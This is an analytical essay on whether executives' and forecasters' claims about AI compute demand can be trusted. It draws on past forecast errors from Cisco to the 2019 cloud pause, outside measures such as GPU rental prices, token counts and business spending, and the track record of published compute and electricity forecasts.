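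Cisco's Carter expected sales to fall by at most 5% in the quarter that had just begun, but they fell by 30%. In April, he said that demand had "consistently exceeded our expectations" for most of 2000 and that the company had kept adding stock to keep up (Cisco, 2001). Cisco had also stored parts and promised to buy more to protect itself against shortages. When orders collapsed, it took a $2.25 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it did not expect to use, according to its annual report (Cisco, 2001). The charge and other one-off costs led to a quarterly loss of $2.69 billion, eWeek reported.

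Chambers made a long-range forecast in November 2000 that Cisco would grow by 30–50% a year in healthy economies, and in August 2001 he still called this "a stretch, but an achievable goal", according to CNNMoney's *Cisco's profit slides* (2001). Over the next five years Cisco's sales grew by about 5% a year. The condition "healthy economies" made the forecast hard to disprove, because Chambers could blame the economy for any miss.

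### The cloud pause of 2019

Hyperscalers raised capex by 43% in 2018, to almost $120 billion, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Capex Jumps 43% in 2018 while Telco Spending Remains Flat* (2019). Nvidia, one of their suppliers, had forecast revenue of $2.7 billion for the quarter to January 2019 but took in $2.2 billion. A glut of gaming chips caused much of the shortfall, but cloud companies had also paused their purchases. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said, "We believe the pause is temporary", as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s shares rise after it beats lowered earnings forecast* (2019).

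Electronic Design reported that growth in Intel's sales to cloud companies dropped from 50% in the third quarter of 2018 to 5% in the first quarter of 2019. The cloud companies had built up stocks of processors and were using those before ordering more. In Fortune's *Intel Shares Slump After Giving Lackluster 2019 Forecast* (2019), one analyst suggested that a shortage of Intel processors in 2018 had led customers to order too many.

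People outside the cloud companies could easily have mistaken this for weak demand, but AWS's sales had grown by 45% in the last quarter of 2018 and rose by 37% over 2019. Suppose a cloud company installs 100,000 processors a quarter and has 50,000 in stock. If it uses up the stock in one quarter, it orders only 50,000, so its supplier's sales to it halve even though it installs as many processors as before.

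Amazon had also been using more of the capacity it already had. Its infrastructure leases grew by 69% in 2017 but only 10% in 2018, and it expected faster growth in 2019, according to the *AMZN Q1 2019 Earnings Call* (2019).

Excluding a large property purchase by Google, hyperscalers' total capex was about 2% lower than a year earlier in each of the first two quarters of 2019. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Capex Takes a Breather in Q1* (2019) predicted a recovery later in the year. The second-quarter fall was mainly due to China, where capex dropped by 37%, according to Synergy Research Group's *A Steep Q2 Decline in China Prevents Hyperscale Operator Capex Growth* (2019). Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Spending on Data Centers up 11% in 2019* (2020) found that capex did recover, ending the year 1% higher in total, with the part spent on data centres up 11%.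 Kress was right too, although Nvidia's data centre revenue stayed below the previous year's level for three quarters before it jumped.

### The slowdown of 2022 and 2023

The next slowdown came in 2022, when the economy weakened and cloud customers looked for ways to cut their bills. Businesses had moved a lot of work to the cloud during the pandemic, and AWS was growing by 37% in the first quarter. Its growth fell to 20% by the last quarter, CIO Dive reported, and Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said the change began in the middle of the third quarter.

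Amazon's backlog of cloud contracts gave no sign that growth in demand was about to slow. In July 2022, Amazon reported that AWS's backlog had grown 65% in a year, to about $100 billion. Customers had signed long contracts, but they could still cut any usage above their contracted minimums.

Microsoft's quarterly forecasts in 2022 followed Azure's slowdown closely but did not predict it. In July, chief financial officer Amy Hood forecast that Azure would grow by 43% in the next quarter, excluding exchange-rate effects, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). Growth was about one point lower, as Fierce Network's *Microsoft’s cloud growth engine slows in its FQ1* reported, and it had also fallen a point short the quarter before. Hood then forecast a further slowdown of five points, according to CRN's *Microsoft Reports PC Trouble, Cloud Growth, SMB ‘Deal Moderation’*, and Azure did slightly better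 than that.

Once the slowdown was under way, Amazon judged its length fairly well. In February 2023, Olsavsky said cost-cutting would hold back AWS for at least the next couple of quarters, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy On AWS*. AWS's growth fell to 12% in the June quarter, stayed there in September and rose to 13% in December. SiliconANGLE's *Don’t be fooled by slowing cloud growth* (2023) also did well, predicting in April that cloud growth would slow in the second quarter, hold steady in the third and pick up in the fourth.

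The executives' long-range optimism also proved right. Nadella said in July 2022 that the cloud would come out of the downturn "even a bigger winner", Fierce Network reported. *Amazon’s cloud business just had its slowest growth in years* (Robison, 2023) reports that Jassy told investors in April 2023 that few people appreciated the coming "deluge" of business from machine learning. That business came, but Jassy had not said when it would, and AWS's growth slowed again the next quarter. A chip maker that had built up stock because of his remark might have waited a year to sell it.

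Guidance on capital spending was also wrong in this period. In October 2022 Meta planned to spend $34–39 billion in 2023 and said that AI capacity accounted for almost all of the increase. It spent $28 billion, partly because it redesigned its data centres and built fewer of the old kind. So even a company's plan for its own AI-driven spending can be much too high.

### When sceptics misread Microsoft

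Outsiders who look for signs of a downturn can also be wrong. A month after its February 2025 report on Microsoft's cancelled leases, TD Cowen went further, saying that Microsoft had abandoned about 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over the previous six months. The analysts concluded that Microsoft had more capacity than its own demand forecast required, and they thought it had decided not to take on some of OpenAI's training work.

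The same analysts reported that Google had taken over some of the abandoned capacity abroad and Meta some of it in the United States. This was evidence against the view of many investors that the cancellations showed falling demand for AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI was arranging to buy compute from Oracle. When a customer moves from one provider to another, the first provider may need fewer buildings even though total demand is rising.

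Microsoft had said all along that it planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres that fiscal year, but it ended the year short of capacity. From September 2025 it signed large contracts to rent compute from specialist AI clouds, including $17.4 billion with Nebius and $9.7 billion with IREN.

The analysts may have understood Microsoft's expectations correctly. At the time, Hood expected supply to catch up with demand, which would have given Microsoft less reason to keep every lease. In that case, the sceptics' mistake was to treat Microsoft's forecast as demand itself. People who take a hyperscaler's spending plans as proof of future demand make the same mistake in the opposite direction.

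### Electricity forecasts that were too high

Forecasters have long overestimated how much electricity computers would need. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in Forbes that half of America's electricity would power the digital economy within a decade. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that American data centres would use more than 100 terawatt-hours a year by 2011, up from 61 in 2006. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later estimated that they used only about 70 terawatt-hours in 2014.

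Eric Masanet and colleagues explained why such forecasts failed in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020). Between 2010 and 2018, the amount of computing in the world's data centres rose about 6.5-fold, but their electricity use rose by only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. Electricity per unit of computing therefore fell by about 84%:

1 − (1.06 ÷ 6.5) = 84%

A forecaster who correctly predicted the growth in computing but assumed no gain in efficiency would have forecast electricity use of about 1,260 terawatt-hours for 2018, six times the actual figure.

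The savings came from better chips, from running several jobs on one server, and from moving work out of small, wasteful server rooms into large data centres. Some of these gains can't be repeated. A site that spends half its power on cooling and other overheads can save up to half by cutting them, but a modern site that spends only a tenth can save no more than a tenth that way.

American data centres' electricity use has since risen quickly. By Lawrence Berkeley's later figures, it went from 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 to 176 in 2023, growth of about 18% a year, with AI servers a major cause. Efficiency is still improving, but the amount of computing has been growing faster. A grid planner who ignored new forecasts because the old ones had been too high would have been badly unprepared.

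### Neglecting what rivals will build

A company can forecast demand correctly and still build too much if it forgets that its rivals see the same demand. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied this in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), using several decades of data on ships that carry dry cargo such as coal and grain. When ships earned a lot, ship prices rose and owners ordered more ships. Those who invested at such times tended to earn poor returns.

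New ships take years to arrive, so an owner who orders one in a boom has to guess what it will earn once rivals' new ships are also in service. Greenwood and Hanson's findings were consistent with owners expecting high demand to last longer than it did and underestimating how many ships their competitors would add.

A simplified example shows how much the second error matters. Suppose the world will need 40 more ships, and four owners each order enough to fill the gap they expect the others to leave. If each foresees only a share s of the others' orders, then:

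total ordered = 40 × 4 ÷ (1 + 3 × s)

| Share of rivals' orders foreseen | Ships ordered |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40 |
| 80% | 47 |
| 50% | 64 |
| 0% | 160 |

If each of four shipowners anticipates only half of the ships the others will order, together they order 60% too many, even though all of them forecast demand correctly.

Shipowners built too many ships even though they could find out how many the yards had on order, so hyperscalers could also overbuild despite publishing their capex plans. Cloud companies are better protected because they sign contracts with customers before chips arrive. A shipowner often orders without a customer, whereas AWS says it has already sold most of its 2027 capacity. Construction by rivals is a greater danger for capacity that opens from 2028 onward, much of which has no buyer yet, and for buildings that will outlast their first tenants' contracts.

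### Unused fibre and busy chips

The next table shows how far some of these forecasts were from the outcome. It uses the bottom of Chambers' range for Cisco's five-year forecast and 100 terawatt-hours for the electricity forecast.

| Forecast | Looking ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Azure revenue, September 2022 quarter | One quarter | −1% |
| Cisco sales, quarter to April 2001 | One quarter | −28% |
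| Cisco sales, year to July 2001 | Nine months | −24% |
| Meta capex, 2023 | Fourteen months | −23% |
| American data centre electricity, 2011 | Four years | About −30% |
| Cisco sales, year to July 2006 | Five years | −66% |

Azure and Cisco both faced a slowdown, but only Cisco's forecast for the next quarter failed badly. Cloud customers mostly keep paying for work they already run, so revenue changes slowly even when growth drops. An equipment maker depends on customers adding capacity, which they can stop doing at once. A chip maker today is therefore more exposed to a slowdown than the hyperscaler it supplies, and shouldn't be reassured by the accuracy of Azure's guidance.

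Fibre companies are a closer match for hyperscalers, since both build capacity and sell the use of it. But most of the fibre lay unused, while AI chips are quickly put to use, as with Oracle's GPUs, which are nearly all occupied. Cloud companies also report revenue from their capacity, which is much better evidence of demand than UUNet's count of its own cables.

AI chips are busy in 2026, but there could still be a surplus in 2029. Network operators were also short of capacity in 1997 and had far too much four years later. In less than a year, Cisco went from a shortage of parts to having stock it couldn't use.

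An AI surplus would probably also be shorter than the fibre glut. If demand keeps growing and companies stop building, the time it takes to fill the spare capacity is:

years to fill = log(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth)

With 2.7% of the fibre in use, traffic had to grow 37-fold to fill it all. That takes about five years if traffic doubles each year and almost eleven if it grows by 40% a year, or longer if new equipment lets each fibre carry more. If cloud companies had 30% more AI capacity than customers wanted, and demand grew by 40% a year, demand would catch up in about nine months. But they would have less time to spare than the fibre companies, because fibre can lie unused in the ground for years, while a chip that sits idle for a year may lose much of its value to newer models.

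### The cases that nobody remembers

Famous failures are a biased sample of investment booms. Suppose 20 of every 100 booms end in a glut, and historians write about half of the gluts but only one in twenty of the other booms. They would describe ten gluts and four successes, and a reader would conclude that 71% of booms end badly, when the true figure is 20%.

People rarely cite forecasts that were far too low as warnings, because such forecasts leave no unused equipment behind. In the early 1980s, consultants reportedly told AT&T that about 900,000 Americans would have mobile phones by 2000. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, there were 97 million subscribers in June of that year, more than a hundred times as many.

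Accurate forecasts attract even less attention. Coffman and Odlyzko describe one from around 1970, when the number of modems in the United States had been growing by about 60% a year. Forecasters predicted that growth would slow to 25–30%, and they were right. That rate appears to have held not only through the 1970s but for most of the next two decades.

The fairest way to choose cases is by what people could see beforehand, such as a reported shortage during a spending boom, rather than by how the boom ended. Four cases here fit: UUNet in 1997, Cisco in 2000, Intel in 2018 and the hyperscalers since 2024. The first three led to a surplus somewhere in the supply chain, but four cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such booms end in surplus. The surpluses also differed greatly in size. The fibre glut bankrupted most of an industry, while Intel's customers had largely used up their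 extra processors within a year. Intel ended 2019 with record sales of $72 billion, slightly above the January forecast that had sent its shares down.

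## Which outside measurements can confirm or contradict the executives?

UUNet's growth claim lasted for years because few people compared it with actual network traffic. Today, anyone can check a cloud executive's claims against AI chip rental prices, the number of tokens models process, chip shipments and business spending. These measurements only approximate compute use, but the cloud companies don't control most of them.

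### Why the rent of an old chip is a good test

Specialist AI clouds and other owners rent out Nvidia chips by the hour. A chip's rent normally falls with age, because newer chips do the same work for less. In a real shortage, customers who can't get new chips take old ones, so the rents of old chips should hold steady or rise.

Matsuoka's cost figures show how far those rents could fall in a surplus. An H100 costs its owner about $0.07 an hour in electricity and $0.25 in staff and upkeep. Because the owner has already paid for the chip, any rent above $0.32 is better than leaving it idle. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100 rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, up 22% in a month. That is about ten times that $0.32 minimum, four years after Nvidia launched the chip.

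The newer B200 rented for $6.75 that day, so the H100 cost 49% as much. But by Matsuoka's figures, the H100 moves data through its memory at only 42% of the B200's speed. Customers were paying more for the same work on the older chip, as one would expect if they couldn't get enough new ones.

Ornn, which sells data on chip rents, also argues that older chips remain useful because of demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its paper *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. If demand for these models does keep older chips useful, a high H100 rent is still evidence of demand for compute, but weaker evidence that new chips are scarce.

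Tunguz (2026) noted in April that spot prices, which customers pay to rent chips without a long commitment, change before contract prices do.

### From rising rents to the first cuts

GPU rents seemed to contradict Microsoft's forecast in late 2025, but the forecast was right. Microsoft was saying that it would be short of capacity until at least June 2026. In November, however, the B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more to rent than the H200, the chip before it, because, as Tunguz reported, supply had flooded the market. By spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* was reporting that H100 rents had risen 40% and that customers had rushed to secure chips at hyperscalers and specialist AI clouds.

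Rents then rose again in the autumn. The table uses Ornn's index of completed deals, and the peaks are calculated from the falls that followed them.

| Rent per hour | 7 September | Peak in November | 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.56 | $7.77 | $6.53 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.95 | $9.07 |

Even after the falls, rental prices were 43% higher than in early September for the H200 and 34% higher for the B200. But SemiAnalysis told clients in late November that SpaceX had cut its prices for small groups of Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. SpaceX资讯 (2026) reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* that the price fell from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google pay for large orders. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were hard to find, and that premium has now almost disappeared.

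Musk replied that SpaceX's average rent was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He said that groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but both statements can be true, because a customer training a large model can't replace one big cluster with many small ones. The next week, implied rental prices rose for the B200, H100 and H200 but fell for the B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

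Rents supported the executives' reports of a shortage through October. Since November the open market has eased, especially for small orders. This doesn't contradict Jassy's claim that AWS has largely sold out for 2027, because customers bought that capacity under long contracts. If rents fall for several more months while Microsoft still reports a shortage, its claim will be harder to believe.

### How thin markets and long contracts distort rents

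Suppose the world has a million AI chips, with 950,000 on long contracts and 50,000 on the open market. If one customer hands back 20,000 chips, the supply on the open market rises by 40%. Rental prices there could collapse even though total use has fallen by at most 2%.

Something similar may have happened in November. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rent. These chips equal about 0.3% of the 16.3 million AI chips that suppliers would ship in 2026, according to a JPMorgan estimate cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

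In a thin market, a few deals can also move an index sharply. The *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* guide compares two indexes of H100 rents in the spring of 2026. Silicon Data's index rose slowly to $2.64 an hour, while Ornn's jumped to about $3.20 and then fell back to $2.63.

Advertised rents differ from what customers pay. In October the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while completed deals averaged $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Spheron (2026), a competitor of CoreWeave, reported that CoreWeave listed the chip at $6.16 in August but offered discounts of up to 60% for long commitments, so a customer could have paid anything from $2.46 to $6.16.

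The average price in a sample can also fall because an expensive provider drops out, even if nobody has cut a price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighting meant to prevent such jumps, and combines listed prices with surveys of contract prices.

Long contracts delay the effect of market changes on a provider's average rent. Suppose a provider rents out 90% of its chips on contracts at $3 an hour and the rest at the market rent. If the market rent halves from $4 to $2, the provider's average rent falls only from $3.10 to $2.90, or 6%. Renewal prices can even rise while the market falls, because they replace prices agreed years earlier. Tunguz (2026) reports in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that CoreWeave's prices rose by 30–50% when leases came up for renewal. That is good evidence that chips have become scarcer since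 the old leases began, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how the market moved last month.

### Trying to rent a machine

Anyone can test reports of a shortage by trying to rent a machine without a contract. For most of 2026 this was difficult. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) cites trackers who said finding eight H100-class chips together at short notice was "no longer routine". But by late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply".

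A failed request shows that a provider has sold or reserved its machines, but customers may not be using them all. Suppose customers have reserved 95 of a provider's 100 machines but run only 60. A new customer who requests ten will be turned away while 35 reserved machines sit idle. The provider also decides how much capacity to set aside for customers without contracts, so it can make machines look scarce or plentiful.

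One engineer's failure to get a machine one afternoon is weak evidence of a shortage. An outsider would learn more by requesting the same type of machine in several regions every hour and recording how often the requests succeed. A falling success rate would be an early sign of a shortage, and a rising one an early sign that it is ending.

### Do token counts exaggerate demand?

Token counts are a closer measure of the work models do than rents are. Google's monthly count rose from 480 trillion in spring 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a nearly sevenfold increase. Over the last seven months of that period, it grew at a rate of about 4.7-fold a year. But Matsuoka's July 2026 paper argues that counts like these overstate demand, and that underlying demand is growing only two- to threefold a year.

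The paper would discount tokens that companies push on users, such as those in AI search summaries, and tokens that providers sell below cost. Both adjustments make sense for an investor who wants to know what customers would willingly pay for, but less sense for forecasting compute use, because chips have to process every token, even if nobody wanted it or paid its full cost.

Subsidised use could still disappear quickly. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models. Its *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted two models from 27 July to 14 August, their daily token use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold. But most of the market share they gained came from other companies' models, so total use rose by much less.

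That result also supports Matsuoka's adjustment for substitution. When a developer moves existing work to OpenRouter, OpenRouter's count grows but the worldwide count does not. The adjustment matters most for a small marketplace.

The paper's point about repetition matters most for compute. AI agents use about fifteen times as many tokens per request as people do, and Matsuoka thinks much of this is agents rereading the same material. Providers can store the results of an earlier reading, and Tunguz notes that these cached tokens cost up to 90% less. If a cached token needs a tenth of the usual work, raising the cached share of tokens from 50% to 80% cuts the average work per token from 55% to 28% of the usual amount. Token counts could then almost double without increasing compute use.

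Finally, the paper warns that agent use began to grow rapidly only in early 2026, so recent growth rates reflect an unusually steep period, and that companies tend to publish token counts when the numbers are impressive. These are good reasons to expect slower growth later, but they don't mean that the tokens already counted needed any less compute.

Matsuoka judged the size of the correction without estimating the five adjustments separately. Spurious tokens inflate the growth rate only if their share of the count rises. Suppose a count rises from 100 to 470. If all of last year's tokens were genuine and true growth was 2.5-fold, 220 of this year's 470, or 47%, would have to be spurious. If half the tokens were spurious in both years, true growth would still be 4.7-fold. Public counts also miss models that companies run on their own machines, which Matsuoka says is becoming more common.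 Growth of two to three times a year is therefore plausible for demand that customers will pay for, but may be too low for tokens processed.

Even the lower estimate would mean fast growth in compute. If each token needs 30% less memory traffic every year, as Matsuoka assumes, the work grows between 1.4-fold (2 × 0.7) and 2.1-fold (3 × 0.7) a year. He expects installed capacity to grow by 45% in 2027 and 40% in 2028. If demand kept growing at the bottom of his range, it would roughly fill the new capacity.

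### More tokens, but little more money

Since July, token volume has kept growing while spending on tokens has nearly stalled. OpenRouter handled about 31 trillion tokens a week in late May, or roughly 135 trillion a month. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* later put the figure at about 250 trillion a month. But Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) reported in November that spending on OpenRouter was flat.

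Ramp, whose cards and payment software many American businesses use, recorded the same change. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Ramp customers' spending on tokens rose 42% in July, then only 1.5% in August and September combined and 1.65% in October, SpaceX资讯 reported. Growth picked up in the month to mid-November, when volume rose 27%, the average price fell 11% and spending rose 12%.

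Forecasters disagree about how strongly use responds to price, even when they look at the same marketplace. Tunguz calculates that a 1% price cut brings 6.8% more tokens on OpenRouter, while Kedrosky sees the effect falling towards zero. Tunguz counts all the growth in use as a response to price cuts, although better models and new customers would have increased use anyway, so his number is almost certainly too high. Kedrosky describes a more recent slowdown, which may not last.

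Token prices can fall while chip rents rise, so falling token prices alone are not a sign of surplus chips. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the average price businesses paid for tokens had fallen 41% since March, and suggested that this undermined the case for building more data centres. But from late August to late November, rents for B200 chips rose 48% while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. Customers had switched to smaller models and used more cached tokens, and software had improved.

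Flat spending matters more for later years. Matsuoka treats rising token counts alongside stalled revenue as the warning sign of a crash, because revenue has to pay for the next round of data centres. Three weak months followed by a better one are not enough to confirm that pattern.

### Why would an AI company rent out its own chips?

In 2026 two large AI developers, Meta and xAI, began renting capacity to others. Matsuoka calls this a "dual signal" because it shows that they own a lot of valuable hardware and, he argues, that they have lowered their forecasts of their own needs.

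The best-known case, SpaceX's rental of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, has another possible explanation. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of slow links and mismatched chips. SpaceX could therefore have had little use for the site even if it wanted more compute for its own models.

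Anthropic's rent was also high, at $1.25 billion a month for more than 200,000 chips, or at most $8.56 per chip-hour. Even a company with plenty of uses for its own chips might rent them out at that price, particularly in the months before going public.

If Meta or SpaceX expected to need less compute, they would probably buy less. Instead, Meta has raised its spending plan, and SpaceX is preparing to install a large number of new Nvidia chips in 2027. They may intend to rent out some of the new capacity too, so this isn't conclusive. But either side can end SpaceX's leases on 90 days' notice, and an owner with a lasting surplus would normally want tenants to commit for longer.

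A lease moves compute from one company to another, so it is weak evidence about worldwide demand. Google's decision to rent from SpaceX supports its executives' claim that the company is short of capacity.

The 50,000 H200s Anthropic gave back are a better reason for doubt, because a company desperate for compute would keep old chips as well as new ones. But those chips draw only about 45 megawatts with cooling, and Broadcom plans to deliver 5 gigawatts of newer TPUs to Anthropic in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Anthropic is probably replacing old machines, though it might have kept them if compute were as scarce as it was in the spring.

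### What chip suppliers know

Chip makers receive orders months before the machines start running. JPMorgan, cited by Parekh, estimates that chip shipments will grow 61% in 2026 and 43% in 2027, reaching 23.3 million chips. Shipments are a good guide to how much hardware companies will install but a poor one to how much of it they will use, as the cloud pause of 2019 showed.

Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to double in each of the next two fiscal years, from $58 billion in 2026 to about $230 billion in 2028. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that demand exceeded this forecast and that Broadcom could ship "significantly more". He kept the forecast lower partly because he doubted that customers would have all the chips running on time. Memory shortages and unfinished buildings could delay customers.

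When shipments double each year, a short delay leaves many chips idle. Suppose Broadcom ships $115 billion of chips evenly through 2027 and $230 billion evenly through 2028. If each chip waits six months to enter service, $115 billion worth, a third of the two-year total, will still be waiting at the end of 2028. With a three-month wait, a sixth will be. A forecaster who counted every shipped chip as running would overestimate compute by 50% in the first case and 20% in the second.

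Tan's doubt deserves weight because a seller gains nothing by suggesting that its products will sit unused. It is also consistent with Microsoft's late deliveries. But he doubted how fast customers could build, not how much compute they wanted.

Broadcom's forecast is a much less independent check on demand itself. It includes 5 gigawatts for Anthropic, whose plans also affect Google's backlog and spending, so all three companies' forecasts depend on Anthropic's estimate of what its customers will want. If those customers need only 3 gigawatts, all three forecasts will have been too optimistic for the same reason. Broadcom is also working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, so it has helped create some of the demand it forecasts.

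The same caution applies to other suppliers. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, said in November that demand would exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026. He can see Dell's orders, but they would look the same whether customers needed every server or had ordered extra in case of delays. Suppliers are most useful on what they can observe directly, such as factory output, cancelled orders and whether a customer has a building ready.

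### Electricity and business spending

Chips need electricity to work, so the power a data centre draws is hard to exaggerate. But power draw shows only current use and doesn't predict future use. Low power draw is also ambiguous, because a half-empty building and a full one with idle chips can draw the same amount. The Texas data centres that drew only half the power their owners had requested did not necessarily have half their chips idle.

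National totals of data centre electricity use arrive late, and Lawrence Berkeley's estimate for 2023 came out only at the end of 2024. Microsoft's report that it added a gigawatt in the June 2026 quarter is newer, but that figure measures the power available to Microsoft, not the power its machines used. Power readings from individual sites would be a better test. If the power drawn by a new Microsoft data centre climbs from 30 to 75 megawatts in the year after it opens, customers or Microsoft's own teams are using the machines.

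Surveys can show how many businesses use AI, but a few heavy users account for most of the compute. TechInformed (2026) reports that 56% of American businesses in Ramp's data paid for AI in July 2026. The top 1% of those that paid spent about $7,401 a month per employee, while the median business spent $12. Among 100 such businesses of equal size, the top one would spend at least twelve times as much as the bottom fifty combined. A survey could therefore show more businesses using AI in a month when compute use fell.

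Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that monthly AI spending at the heaviest-spending 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee, while the share of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic edged up. The fall may partly reflect engineers' August holidays or late transactions not yet counted. Late transactions had just raised Ramp's July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000, a revision nearly as large as the reported fall. The sample also misses companies that buy AI directly through large contracts or cloud marketplaces, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

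### Shortage, duplicate orders or overbuilding?

Current measurements are consistent with a real shortage that has begun to ease. Old chips still rent for far more than they cost to run, and token use is growing quickly. Flat spending in the autumn and unsold servers in November could be early signs of overbuilding, but both are recent.

Duplicate orders are the hardest possibility to rule out, because they look like a real shortage until deliveries catch up. If the H200's rental price falls back below its September level of $4.56 while cloud companies still report long queues, duplicate orders will become a more likely explanation for them.

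| Measurement | Real shortage | Duplicate orders | Overbuilding | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents of older chips | Hold or rise | Rise, then drop suddenly | Fall towards running costs | H200 up 43% since early September, but 16% below its peak |
| On-demand machines | Hard to get | Hard to get, while reserved machines stand idle | Easy to get, often at a discount | Scarce for most of the year; unsold servers in November |
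| Tokens processed | Grow with capacity | Grow more slowly than orders | Grow more slowly than capacity | Still growing fast |
| Spending on tokens | Rises | Rises more slowly than orders | Stalls or falls | Almost flat August–October, then up 12% in a month |
| Chip orders and shipments | Customers install chips as soon as sites are ready | Orders fall when waiting times shorten | Chips wait even where sites are ready | Orders still rising; Broadcom doubts that sites will be ready |
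| Power drawn | Rises soon after a site opens | Far below what owners requested | Far below what installed chips could use | About half of requests in Texas; too little data on individual sites |
| Heaviest business users | Spend more | Spend more, but less than orders imply | Cut back for several months | Down 9.7% in August, possibly because of holidays |

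## How do forecasters of AI compute use these statements, and how can they correct for error?

Grid planners and AI researchers usually start from a published forecast rather than building their own from earnings calls. That forecast may already include the cloud companies' plans. If it does, they count the same plans twice when they treat capex guidance as extra evidence. To avoid this, they need to know what went into the forecast.

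### Where the numbers come from

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Its compute figures come from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Dean expected that each year chips would become 1.35 times as efficient, in line with the past trend, and suppliers would make 1.65 times as much chip area. Together these would multiply computing power by about 2.2 a year.

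Dean based the figure for chip area on physical limits on chip packaging and fast memory, which depend partly on suppliers' plans. TSMC, which makes most AI chips, had announced that it would expand packaging 1.6-fold a year. Dean expected it to expand faster, then lowered the estimate because newer chips are harder to make.

He used hyperscalers' capex plans only to divide the world total among its owners. For example, he assumed that Microsoft would spend 70% of its planned $80 billion on AI servers. The plans he used for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta proved too low, but this affected only his estimates of who owned the chips.

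The research group Epoch AI relied on guidance more directly. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), it noted that hyperscalers' capex was growing by about 70% a year and that the companies had forecast similar growth for 2026. It inferred that the world's AI compute would grow about as fast as in 2025, when it tripled. A footnote gave a range of two- to threefold growth.

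The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast electricity instead of chips. The key input to IEA's *Energy demand from AI* was the industry's own projections of server shipments. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, describe how analysts make such projections. They combine manufacturers' production plans with data on chip factories, memory output and capital spending. The Berkeley team then calculates:

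electricity = servers installed × average power per server × overhead for cooling and other equipment

Average power depends on how heavily servers are used, which companies don't disclose in their plans. In 2024 the Berkeley team assumed that AI servers answering users' requests would run at 40% of their computing capacity. After talking to industry experts, the team lowered this to 20% by 2030, though it still had almost no measurements. If these servers ran at 30% and drew more power when idle, American data centres would use 21% more electricity in 2030. Installing 15% fewer AI chips would reduce the total by only 11%.

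Company plans also help forecasters only for the next few years. In a conference talk, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Sarah Smith (2025) said that forecasts for the next three to four years could draw on chip orders and buildings under construction, but that longer forecasts were much more speculative. The 2026 report gives a shorter period for orders, which it says cover only the next six months to two years.

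### How accurate have these forecasts been?

All four forecasters have made predictions that outsiders can now partly check.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 | 20 million sold, perhaps 12–16 million running |
| Epoch AI | Compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026 | 2.6-fold growth in a year, reported in November 2026 |
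| IEA | World data centre electricity in 2025 | Up 17%, as projected |
| Smith and colleagues | American data centre electricity in 2024 | 192 terawatt-hours, at the low end of the range |

Dean's figure was 10% too low if chips count as soon as they are sold. If they count only once they are running, it was too high by an eighth to a half, depending on how long installation takes. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the data can't show whether Dean's figure was too high or too low. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run.

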